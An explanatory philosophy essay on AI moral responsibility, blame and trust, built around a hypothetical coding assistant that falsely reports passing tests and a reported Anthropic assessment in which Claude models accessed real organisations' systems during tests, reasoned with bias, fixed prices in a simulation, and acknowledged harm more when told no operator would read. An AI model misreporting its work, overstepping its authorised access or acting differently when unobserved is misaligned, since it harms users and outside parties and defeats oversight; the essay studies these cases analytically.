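# Can AI systems be held responsible, and can they learn from losing our trust?

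## What does it mean to hold someone responsible?

Someone is morally responsible for what they do when they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Philosophers built their theories of responsibility around human adults, and worked out its limits by considering animals, small children and people with certain mental illnesses. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer customers and handle money on people's behalf. When these systems do the job badly or misreport what they have done, as they sometimes do, people respond much as they would to a colleague, by getting angry, withdrawing their trust or trying to correct the system. Whether a machine can deserve these responses is a separate question from whether they achieve anything, but both depend on what responsibility, blame and trust mean among humans.

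### A false report from a coding assistant

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to repair a program and then run the automatic tests that check whether the code still works. The assistant edits the code but never runs the tests, then tells the programmer that they all passed. The programmer releases the program, and a fault that the tests would have caught reaches the customers.

The assistant has two parts, a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the probabilities it computes for a given text. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In later rounds,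 people or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The weights usually don't change in ordinary use. To turn the model into an agent, developers put it in a loop. The surrounding program sends the model the user's request and a record of everything so far, and the model produces either a message to the user or a command, such as one that runs the tests. If it produces a command, the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The command to run the tests and the sentence "all tests passed" are therefore outputs of the same kind, and a basic loop doesn't prevent the model from producing the sentence without first running the tests.

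### Cause, task, liability and moral responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several relations. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four of them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* reproduces. The captain's job made him responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. Hart's other two senses are liability and capacity, and rumours that the captain was insane put his capacity in doubt.

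Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, since even a hurricane can be responsible for ruining a harbour. Responsibility for a task concerns future conduct, so a lawyer has responsibilities to a client before anything has gone wrong. Legal liability is exposure to what a court can impose, and someone can be liable without being at fault, as when an employer has to pay for damage that a careless employee did. Moral responsibility requires that a person stand in the right relation to their conduct for others to hold them to account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

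The assistant's false report helped cause the customers' trouble, and the programmer had given the assistant the task of running the tests, but neither fact settles whether it bears any moral responsibility. This is easy to miss because people also use the word "blame" for mere causes. In *Causal Blame*, Chislenko imagines a forensic expert who blames the brakes for a car crash. Her supervisor blames the driver, who braked late, and an office worker nearby angrily agrees. The expert is only identifying a cause. The supervisor may be doing the same, even though the target is a person, and the office worker might not be able to tell whether her own blame goes further. Similarly, someone who says "I blame the coding assistant" may be holding it morally responsible or only identifying it as a cause.

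### Three kinds of moral responsibility

There may be more than one kind of moral responsibility. In a 1996 reply to Susan Wolf, Gary Watson distinguished attributing conduct to a person from holding them to account for it. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguished three kinds.

Attributability is about whether an act or attitude expresses the agent's own values or concerns. Shoemaker gives the example of a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. On Shoemaker's account, she can offer no reasons that justify her care, but it still reveals something about who she is.

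Answerability concerns whether others can properly ask someone to justify or explain an outcome. For example, George's wife Martha drops heavier hints each year about the anniversary present she would like, but each year he brings carnations, her least favourite flower. Martha can fairly ask him why, and she mostly feels disappointed.

Someone is accountable when it is appropriate to blame them, sanction them or demand that they make amends. In the example of accountability, Martha finds proof that George has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. This time he has violated the basic terms of their marriage, and she intends to make him suffer for it.

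Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, her reply to Shoemaker, argues that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability. The mother does have reasons for her feelings, Smith argues, and they lie in her history with her son, since she would hardly feel the same if she had given him up at birth. Now suppose that one year Martha loses her temper over the carnations. Shoemaker would apparently have to say that George is now accountable and not only answerable, even though George has done exactly what he did in the original story and only Martha's reaction has changed. Smith concludes that affairs deserve a harsher response than carnations because they are worse, and that no second kind of responsibility is needed to explain the difference.

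This is a good argument about George, who has all the capacities of an ordinary adult, but it is weaker for people who have only some of them, the subject of Shoemaker's later book. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of that book, explains that the three kinds of responsibility track character, judgement, and regard for other people. A psychopath's cruelty can belong to his character and earn disdain. Yet on Shoemaker's view the anger that goes with accountability is out of place, because that anger is a demand that its target appreciate what he has done to someone, and the psychopath cannot. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be the reverse case, poor at weighing reasons but able to feel what she has done to another person. Talbert is not persuaded about the psychopath, and thinks that anger at unjustifiable cruelty can be a form of blame even when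 there is no hope of making the cruel person understand. Still, these cases give a practical reason to distinguish the three kinds, because if people can have some of these capacities without the others, we should not assume that a machine with one of them has them all.

### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for being responsible for an act. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) illustrates them with a car crash. The control condition requires that the act originate in the agent, without compulsion, so the driver must have caused the crash and acted voluntarily. The knowledge condition requires that the agent not be ignorant of what they are doing. A driver who was texting may have picked up the phone voluntarily without thinking about the danger, but this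 ignorance is a poor defence because it is generally enough that the driver could and should have known. When a harm seems to call for someone to bear responsibility and nobody meets the conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

Control is the harder condition to define. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt challenged the natural view that people control an act only if they could have done something else. In his example, a man named Jones is considering some action. Another man, Black, wants him to do it and will interfere with his deliberation if he shows signs of backing out. Jones goes ahead on his own, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Critics reply that Black needs some sign of what Jones will do. If the sign guarantees Jones's choice, Frankfurt has assumed that prior causes settle what Jones does, which many people think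 rules out responsibility. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could have done otherwise after all.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza agreed with Frankfurt, and proposed that responsibility depends on whether the process that produces an act is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The responses must follow an intelligible pattern. Their example, which appears in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, is a person who would refuse to pay a thousand dollars for a basketball ticket but would pay two thousand. This person responds to price, but in a way that shows no grasp of it. The pattern must also include responses to some moral reasons. One attraction of this account is that people can partly investigate control by changing the reasons and watching whether the conduct changes too.

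### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson asked what people are doing when they hold one another responsible. His answer centred on what he called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show. An accidental injury may hurt as much as one inflicted out of contempt, but only the second warrants full resentment. Strawson held that being prone to these feelings means demanding a reasonable degree of regard from other people.

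Excuses and exemptions both show that resentment is out of place, but in different ways. An excuse shows that the agent did not disregard anyone on this occasion. A colleague who passes on a wrong figure, with no reason to doubt it, has an excuse, but others can still demand that they take care with figures in future. An exemption shows that such a demand does not properly apply to this agent, or does not apply yet. When a three-year-old says she has washed her hands but has not, her parents correct her, perhaps sharply, but she is not yet a full participant in the relationships in which adults hold each other responsible for telling the truth. Strawson thought that people take an "objective attitude" towards those who are exempt and see someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". AI developers also use the word "train" for what they do to a model.

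The two pleas, excuse and exemption, would require different evidence in the coding assistant's case. Suppose the assistant did issue the command, but a broken tool returned a false message of success. That would work like an excuse, and anyone could establish it from the record of that one session. No session record could establish an exemption, because that depends on what kind of thing the assistant is and on whether a demand for honesty can be addressed to it.

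Strawson's approach has a weakness that matters more for machines than for his own examples. On one reading, people are responsible because others hold them responsible, and no further fact could make this practice right or wrong. A community that began to resent its software would then make the software responsible. R. Jay Wallace, who shares much of Strawson's outlook, accepts that facts about responsibility depend on human practices but argues that those practices include a standard of fairness. It is unfair to hold someone to a demand that they cannot understand or meet. The community could therefore be wrong to hold its software responsible if the software cannot understand or meet its demands.

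### Blame

Blame, in the sense that concerns moral agents, is a response to someone for conduct, an attitude or a trait that the blamer takes to be wrong or bad. Philosophers disagree about which response it is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) collects counterexamples to nearly every candidate. If blame were only a judgement that someone acted badly, a criminal who admires the skill of his partner's crime while recognising that it was wrong would be blaming him. If blame had to be an emotion such as anger, it would be hard to blame Nero for burning Rome, since few people now feel much about it. T. M. Scanlon proposes a less emotional account, in which to blame someone is to judge that they have damaged your relationship and to revise your attitudes and intentions towards them accordingly. You might stop confiding in a friend who repeated a secret, for example,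 without getting angry. Wallace objected that this "leaves the blame out of blame". Others hold that blame is whatever serves as moral protest, but people often blame others without expressing it, and it is hard to see whom an unexpressed protest would address.

Given this record, it seems better to treat blame as a range of responses, from anger and open rebuke to a quiet change in the terms of a relationship. Anger that demands remorse requires a target capable of remorse, while a decision to stop confiding in someone requires much less of them.

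Whether an AI system is blameworthy is also a different question from whether blaming it makes sense. Being blameworthy means deserving blame. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) takes the strictest version of this idea from Derk Pereboom. In this version, people deserve blame simply because they did the act while understanding its moral status, whatever good or harm the blaming does. Someone can deserve blame in this sense even when blaming them would be wrong or pointless, perhaps because they already reproach themselves, the would-be blamer recently did the same thing, or the evidence is too thin.

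Blame can also be useful when its target does not deserve it. Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart justified blame by its effects on future conduct, and critics pointed out that this could, in exceptional cases, justify blaming a person everyone knows is innocent. Gogoshin's survey of the purposes of blame includes deterring wrongdoing, making people more sensitive to moral reasons, bringing a wrongdoer to see what they did, and working out what people owe one another when circumstances change. Some of these purposes require the target to understand the message, but others could be achieved through blame's effect on bystanders. A programmer who complains in public about the false test report might put other users on their guard or push the company to fix its product, even if the assistant does not deserve blame.

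### Trust and reliance

Trust involves a similar distinction. If you rely on an alarm clock and its battery dies, you are annoyed and replace it. But when a friend you trusted forgets a promise to wake you, you may feel let down and expect an apology. Trust adds something to reliance, which on many accounts is an expectation that the other party will respond to the fact that you are counting on them, though theories differ on this. The programmer relied on the assistant's report and will probably run the tests by hand next time. Whether that also counts as withdrawing trust depends on whether the programmer ever trusted the assistant or only relied on it, as one relies on an alarm clock.

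## Could an AI system deserve blame?

An alarm clock doesn't deserve blame when its battery dies. It has no aims, so its failure to ring can't show that it cared too little about waking its owner. Several philosophers argue that some AI systems differ from clocks in this respect. They have to show that a machine can be an agent, and that what it does can reflect badly on it as well as on the people who built it.

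### Machines and corporations as agents

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), approaches machines by way of organisations. He counts an entity as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the part of desires or goals.
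- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and walks there meets all three conditions. The coding assistant seems to meet them too, since it keeps track of the state of a program, works towards repairing it and issues commands to do so.

One might doubt that a program literally has goals, and List answers a similar doubt about firms and states. He argues that if nobody can explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, that is a provisional reason to think it really has them, just as physicists' need for electromagnetic fields is a reason to think the fields are real. Economists, for example, explain what a firm does by treating it as an agent in pursuit of profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the superpowers as players in a game. Daniel Dennett went further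 and held that anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is one. For List, successful prediction is only fallible evidence that an entity meets the three conditions.

List also uses organisations to show why non-human agency might matter for responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law focused on individuals, and the responsibility it assigned seemed far too small for what had happened. List suggests the company itself could have borne the rest. But he doesn't think an entity becomes responsible merely because nobody else is, since that would make hurricanes responsible for the damage they do.

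An agent must therefore qualify on its own merits, and List sets three further conditions for this. It must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, it must have access to the information it needs to make them, and it must control which option it takes. The last two are close to the traditional conditions of knowledge and control. The first separates a responsible agent from a dog, which has goals but will not change its conduct in response to a moral argument. A well-organised company can change its conduct in this way. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can exchange reasons with it. Philip Pettit calls such an entity "conversable".

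List acknowledges a weak point in the analogy. A company may be open to argument only because its members are, and a machine has no members. List replies that the whole only needs to have the capacity, however it came by it, and that engineers would have to produce it in a machine by some other mechanism. This is a fair answer to the claim that no machine could ever qualify, but it gives no reason to think that a particular machine does. List wrote in 2021 that a big gap remained between pursuing goals and moral agency. Language models have since become fluent at exchanging reasons with their users, so they look conversable, but it is unclear whether the reasons they give have much to do with what they go on to do.

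### Blameworthiness as a lack of good will

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) make the bolder claim that some current or near-future systems can deserve blame. Their standard is less demanding because they are concerned only with attributability, and by blame they mean a bad opinion of the agent together with disapproval of its conduct. Suppose Babila steps on your foot because she wants to hurt you. Unlike an accidental step, her act shows cruelty, which makes disapproval of her fitting. You can disapprove of her without being angry or thinking that she deserves punishment or owes you an explanation.

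Their main example is a pair of taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules is usually profitable, but that breaking them can be more so when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis can't drive round him, stopping would take time and the passengers are deep in conversation, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and information and has learned the same lessons from experience, does the same. Travis is plainly ruthless. Anyone who denies that Tesber is also blameworthy has to find a relevant difference between them.

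The argument that there is no such difference has four premises. In these premises, an intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

1. An agent is blameworthy for what it does if the explanation is that it intrinsically desires something bad, or that it lacks an intrinsic desire for something good.
2. Some AI systems can have intrinsic desires.
3. Some of these systems lack a desire for the good that is at stake.
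4. The lack of that desire explains some of the harm they do.

The account of blameworthiness comes from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their view, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, and a decent agent cares about relieving suffering, telling the truth and not killing people, among other things. An agent's "quality of will" depends on which of these it cares about. Other philosophers tie caring to emotions or to judgements about what is valuable. Altehenger and colleagues set these views aside without refuting them, because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions or make such judgements. A reader who thinks that caring requires feeling can therefore reject the argument at this point.

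Whether machines have desires depends on what a desire is, and Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories. On the simplest, you desire something if you are disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as profitable, and this tendency doesn't serve any deeper one. A related theory defines a desire as a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. Evolution or learning gave human states their functions, and designers or training can give a machine's states theirs.

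The reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder hold, locates desires in a learning system. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella, and she smiles when he answers her step correctly. Seeing her smile triggers a learning signal in his brain, which strengthens the connection between seeing that step and making his own. On this theory, for Louis to want people to smile at him is for his learning system to respond to smiles in this way. Many AI systems learn by a comparable mechanism, and Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber's learning system responds to profit. Only the last theory, on which a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, makes it hard to attribute desires to machines. Altehenger and colleagues think the question is open even on that theory, because nobody knows which physical conditions are enough for feelings.

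The reward theory fits today's language models less well than it fits Tesber. Tesber has its own learning mechanism, whereas a typical coding assistant was adjusted by separate software, which stopped when training ended. If having a desire requires a working reward system, the assistant may have lost its desires when it was released, or they may always have belonged to the training software. The other two functional theories avoid this odd result because they can be applied to the finished system. But anyone who relies on one of them to blame a current model under Arpaly and Schroeder's account of blameworthiness has to combine that account with a theory of desire that Arpaly and Schroeder don't hold.

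The argument also needs to show that a missing desire can explain an outcome. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but the absence of aliens bringing eternal life to every creature on Earth cannot, even though their arrival would also have saved the crops. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, an absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing is present, and makes a difference, in some situation not too different from the actual one. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's missing desire not to kill people meets this test, because a programmer could easily have given Tesber that desire, or Tesber could have acquired it by learning, and it would then have stopped.

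For the coding assistant, the missing desire would be a desire to tell the truth. If it falsely reported that tests had passed because its training had made it pursue users' approval and given it no concern for accuracy, the report would show a lack of good will. But it is hard to know whether that explanation is right. Nobody can stipulate a trained model's goals the way Altehenger and colleagues stipulate that Tesber cares only about profit. A single falsehood could result from several different goals or from a mistake.

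In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Daniel Tigard (2021) draws on Strawson, Watson and Shoemaker to ask which of the ways people hold one another responsible could also work on a machine, rather than trying to widen the idea of agency until machines fit it. He considers sanctions among other mechanisms, but expects them to work less well on a system that is more intelligent than humans. He also grants that what he describes will differ from the robust responsibility we ascribe to people.

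This makes Tigard's account hard to refute by listing things that machines lack. But it describes how we might treat machines, and a community can treat something as responsible when it isn't. To show that a machine deserves to be treated as responsible, he would need an argument like List's or Altehenger and colleagues'. Without one, he can justify the practice only by its usefulness.

### Moral understanding

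A language model might write fluently about right and wrong without understanding either. If so, it does not meet List's requirement of moral judgement, and holding it to moral demands would be unfair by Wallace's standard.

Altehenger and colleagues can accept this, since their kind of blame does not require moral understanding. We call Travis ruthless without checking whether he understands why killing is wrong. We could call him ruthless even if he were a psychopath, since Shoemaker's psychopath also earns disdain for his cruelty. But the example is persuasive partly because readers picture Travis as a normal adult who could have understood and didn't bother.

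Whether current models meet List's stricter demand is partly an empirical question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its model Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but in a simulated business test it fixed prices and produced a justification for doing so. The model could evidently classify the practice correctly, which is part of what List asks for, but it did not act on that classification. People also act against their own judgement, though we usually have other evidence that their judgement is sincere, such as guilt or a lasting effort to do better.

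### Consciousness and harm

In a 2007 paper on military robots, Robert Sparrow argued that we can't hold a machine responsible because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. John Danaher added in 2016 that people look for someone to punish when an agent does harm, and that robots will do more and more harm without being suitable targets. Carissa Véliz (2021) holds that an algorithm without sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, has no desires and no quality of will.

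Altehenger and colleagues reject Véliz's view but don't answer it in detail. They reply to Sparrow that disapproval of Tesber is not a punishment and does not have to hurt. List likewise thinks an entity must be conscious to matter morally in its own right, but not to be responsible. He again uses corporations as his model, since courts fine them even though they have no feelings.

The corporate comparison is weaker here than it was for agency. A fine costs a company's owners money, and its managers can respond by changing how the company behaves. A fine would cost an AI system without property nothing, and if its owner had to pay, the owner, not the system, would have a reason to change. So the reply defends attributability, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's objection to the idea that a machine deserves to suffer for what it did.

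Some people doubt the premise that AI systems can't be harmed. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained cruelty towards its models, although the company says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If they do suffer, Sparrow's objection loses its main support, but anyone who wanted to punish a model would have to justify hurting it.

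### Goals that other people installed

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that no robot, however sophisticated, can be responsible, because other agents gave it its character. They compare robots to victims of manipulation, such as someone who kills because of values that neuroscientists secretly implanted in him. Many philosophers would deny that he was responsible, and every robot likewise gets its values from engineers.

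Altehenger and colleagues answer that most philosophers who use such cases are asking whether it would be unfair to inflict harmful blame on the victim, which leaves milder judgements open. Whether a terrible childhood or the neuroscientists made Travis ruthless, it may be unfair to sanction him, but he is still ruthless. List makes the related point that parents do a great deal to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. AI systems, like people, can also learn new goals after receiving their first ones.

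Anthropic's account of its own training provides a concrete example of this dispute. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the incidents. One version had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic released the other version, which had not practised on them, because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake and probably helped to make the model unusually badly behaved. If Mythos 5 is reckless, that is true regardless of who made it so, and to that extent Altehenger and colleagues are right. But a sanction would punish the model for a disposition that Anthropic had selected over an available alternative, so Hakli and Mäkelä's objection still applies to sanctions.

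The two versions of Mythos 5 are also relevant to the claim that a missing desire can explain harm. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, the copy's median score was 2 and the released model's was 4. So a better-behaved Mythos 5 was a real option, much more realistic than the aliens who might have saved the crops.

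### Toddlers and animals

Dogs and toddlers also have goals and lack a settled concern for other people's rights. If lacking a desire for the good is enough to deserve blame, a dog that bites a child would seem to deserve it, but almost everyone exempts dogs from blame.

Altehenger and colleagues reply that a dog's biology prevents it from having a desire not to kill people. No situation close to the actual one contains a dog with that desire, so the lack of it doesn't explain the bite. Nothing similar prevents Tesber from having it. The reply is ingenious, but it makes Tesber blameworthy partly because its programmers could so easily have given it a better goal, which is also an excellent reason to blame the programmers. Toddlers are a problem for the reply as well, because most will acquire the missing concern within a few years, so it isn't a remote possibility for them.

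Altehenger and colleagues' second defence is to accept the result. If blame is only a negative judgement and disapproval, they say, it would not be so bad if toddlers and some animals were blameworthy too. That may be consistent, but it shows how little this kind of blame involves. List can exempt toddlers and dogs more naturally, because toddlers can't yet judge their options as right or wrong and dogs never can. On List's account, an AI system must also be able to make such judgements to deserve blame.

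### Did Anthropic's models act recklessly?

Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a fictional exercise in which the model had to find secret information on a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, which it calls biased reasoning.

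Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In moral argument and in many legal systems, a reckless person is, more specifically, someone who is aware of a serious risk to others and goes ahead without a good enough reason. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) offers a formal definition of responsibility for machines that also requires some form of awareness of an action's possible moral consequences.

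The models took a real risk for little benefit. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered real users' records to gain only the solution to an exercise. The instructions partly excuse the models, because they contained a false statement about the internet and none of them listed which systems were off limits. A human tester could offer both excuses, but only until the evidence made it unreasonable to keep believing the instructions.

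Awareness is much harder to establish. In the reasoning it wrote before each action, Mythos 5 usually described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic at first took such statements as a guide to what its models believed, but later wrote that it should not have. It then showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, so the model could recognise the signs, but during the incident it had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

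Anthropic also edited the record of the session and had the model continue from there, to see what would change its conduct. This is close to a test of control as Fischer and Ravizza describe it. In one edit, made just before Mythos 5 committed itself to its most harmful plan, Anthropic added evidence that the surroundings were real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence. When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never continued with the original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. So the model changed its conduct when told explicitly that the system was real, but hardly at all when this was only likely. A person who behaved this way would be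 a good example of recklessness rather than malice.

Another experiment weakens this reading. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the record to leave alone any system the task did not name. When the reminder was the last thing in the record, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. When three steps of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A settled indifference to other people's interests should not depend so heavily on how recent the reminder was. Some of what looks like recklessness may be a tendency to continue whatever the record already contains.

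The evidence about Opus 4.7 points more towards negligence, because the model apparently never considered whether its authorisation covered a real company's system until someone asked. When questioned at various points, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not extend that far. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its conduct, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading.

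An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica, but it stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, however, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. A single session is no better evidence for praise than for blame. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon the exercise, which had become impossible, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried seven more times. Anthropic is less concerned about this case, though the model hardly ever considered that it might be harming outsiders.

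Anthropic therefore has good evidence that its models did unjustified harm, handled evidence in a biased way and, in the case of Mythos 5, gave little weight to the possibility that the harm was real. It lacks good evidence that they were aware of the risk in the way recklessness ordinarily requires. Its tools for reading a model's internal states gave hints that Mythos 5 registered its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated, but those tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive. Its researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Under List's definition of agency, a belief is a state that represents how things are and guides action. Even by that modest standard the case is unclear, because the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers ordinarily but in 27% when it was told that no operator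 would read the reply.

### Which kind of responsibility the arguments support

Altehenger and colleagues argue only for attributability, and Mythos 5 is a plausible candidate. If its disregard of possible harm is a stable disposition, it is fair to call the model reckless in Anthropic's sense and to disapprove of what it did. The effect of the reminders is the main reason to doubt that the disposition is stable.

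An agent that met List's conditions would be answerable, because it could judge its own conduct and answer objections to it. List also suggests that responsible machines might pay fines or compensation from assets set aside for the purpose, which is a form of accountability. But he argues only that a machine could meet these conditions, and the incidents suggest that current models don't reliably act on the moral judgements they produce. Tigard describes ways to hold machines accountable but doesn't show that they deserve it. According to Altehenger and colleagues, he argues in another paper from 2021 that AI systems can be blameworthy in the sense of answerability.

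None of these arguments shows that an AI system could deserve blame in Pereboom's strict sense, in which an agent deserves blame simply because it knowingly did wrong. Such an agent must understand the moral status of its act and, if the blame is meant to hurt, be able to suffer. The evidence from the incidents does not settle whether Mythos 5 has that understanding, and nobody knows whether it can suffer.

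## Does blaming an AI system serve a purpose if the system does not deserve it?

A programmer who shouts at a coding assistant for its false report may be blaming something that doesn't deserve it. The shouting could still serve a purpose, because blame does more than give wrongdoers what they deserve. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that people have a reason to blame AI systems even if no such system is ever blameworthy. This argument doesn't depend on the one they made with a third philosopher, that Tesber, the self-driving taxi, is ruthless.

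Altehenger and Menges start from the claim that blame among humans has several good effects, which they call its valuable functions. If blaming a new kind of target would still have enough of these effects, that is a reason to blame targets of that kind. They argue that blaming AI systems would have enough of them. The resulting reason is *pro tanto*, which means that it counts in favour of blaming AI systems but other considerations can outweigh it.

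The argument covers only systems that meet List's three conditions for agency, which are having something like beliefs, having something like goals, and acting on them. This restriction matters because it excludes things like rivers. Cursing a river might show sympathy for flood victims and even comfort them, but the river has no priorities to object to. Altehenger and Menges most often use the example of a self-driving car whose priorities are objectionable because it puts saving its passengers time ahead of pedestrians' safety.

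### The functions of blame

Altehenger and Menges set aside the popular view that blame is valuable because it makes the guilty suffer as they deserve. They deny that anyone's suffering is good in itself. Like Sparrow, they also doubt that blame can harm an AI system, and they think it far-fetched to assume that such systems all want to avoid reproach. They admit that this is only a sketch, and they don't claim that harm is impossible.

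Blame can also change what its target does next. An AI system would need some way to recognise blame and learn from it, and they describe two. In one, the system passes complaints on to a human supervisor, who decides whether they are fair and adjusts the system's priorities. In the other, developers train the system on a large collection of blaming responses, and it keeps learning from new ones by itself. They think machines might even be better at this than people, because a well-programmed machine would not blame its critic in return, or accept a criticism and then fail to act on it out of weakness of will, as a person may.

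Blame is not a reliable way to change the behavior of systems like today's language models. Claude Fable 5's price-fixing showed that a model can state a lesson without reliably following it. A rebuke typed into a chat also normally affects only that session. It can have a lasting effect if the developer collects it and uses it in training, so the developer usually has to respond to the blame before the model can learn from it.

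When you blame a friend for telling a cruel joke about you, you usually start a conversation in which she can explain herself, dispute your view of the joke or ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges thought in 2024 that no AI system at the time could do its part in such a conversation, because none could explain or justify how it had reached its decisions. They included chatbots such as ChatGPT in this claim. It is still unclear how accurately such chatbots explain their decisions.

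Their more original point is that the conversation can go on without the wrongdoer. People still condemn American slaveholders, who are long dead and can't explain, apologise or improve. This helps the living recognise moral reasons and avoid similar wrongs. In the same way, people can argue about what the self-driving car did without the car taking part.

Protest doesn't need the wrongdoer's cooperation either. By blaming the car, pedestrians declare that a quicker ride home does not justify endangering them. Altehenger and Menges cite Talbert, who holds that protest is largely for the protester and fellow sufferers, and makes sense even if it never changes anyone's mind.

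Onlookers also learn something about a person when she blames someone. When someone at work angrily objects to a colleague's racist joke, the victim learns that she has an ally, and everyone else learns which standards the objector holds. This information is fairly reliable because blame is almost automatic and hard to fake. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objected aloud would send the same signals to the other diners, whether or not the robot understood. They expect this use of blame to matter more as machines take over work that people also do.

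Blame's remaining function, the one Scanlon emphasises, is to revise a relationship. Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, is supposed to take the utmost care over the staff plan. If he got careless, his employer might give the task to someone else. If an AI system had the job and began to put bargain hunting ahead of the staff plan, the household would do much the same. People also revise their relationships with organisations. After a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a Munich football stadium in 2021 and injured two spectators, a donor might reasonably have given less for a while. Scanlon requires only that each party can make decisions and can regularly, and not by accident, meet the standards of the relationship. Altehenger and Menges think that many AI systems can do this. But the household's response is hard to tell apart from that of someone who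 stops relying on a dead alarm clock.

Blame needs a response from the system only when its purpose is to change the system's conduct or to get an explanation from it. Protest, signalling and conversation among people affect victims and onlookers, and revising a relationship works by changing what the blamer does next. Most doubts about machine minds are therefore irrelevant to the argument. But if blame needs nothing from the machine, people could usually aim it elsewhere with the same effect. Pedestrians who denounce the car's manufacturer are also standing up for their safety, and the manufacturer can change the car. Altehenger and Menges partly answer this by arguing that a victim sometimes needs support at once and the real culprit isn't available. That may well be true in the restaurant, but it is less plausible for a newspaper column or a parliamentary hearing, where people have time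 to choose their target.

Blaming someone who doesn't deserve it is normally unfair. Altehenger and Menges reply that it is unfair largely because blame does harm, so the objection fails if blame can't harm the machine. This reply is less reassuring to anyone who thinks AI systems might be able to suffer.

### Designing machines to respond to blame

Designers could also build machines that respond more to blame. Tigard and colleagues have argued that some robots and AI systems should be socially responsive, meaning that they can recognise nearby people's social and emotional signals and respond suitably. For example, a care robot that spilled a resident's tea might notice her annoyance, check whether she was hurt and offer to clean up, without having to feel remorse or pretend to.

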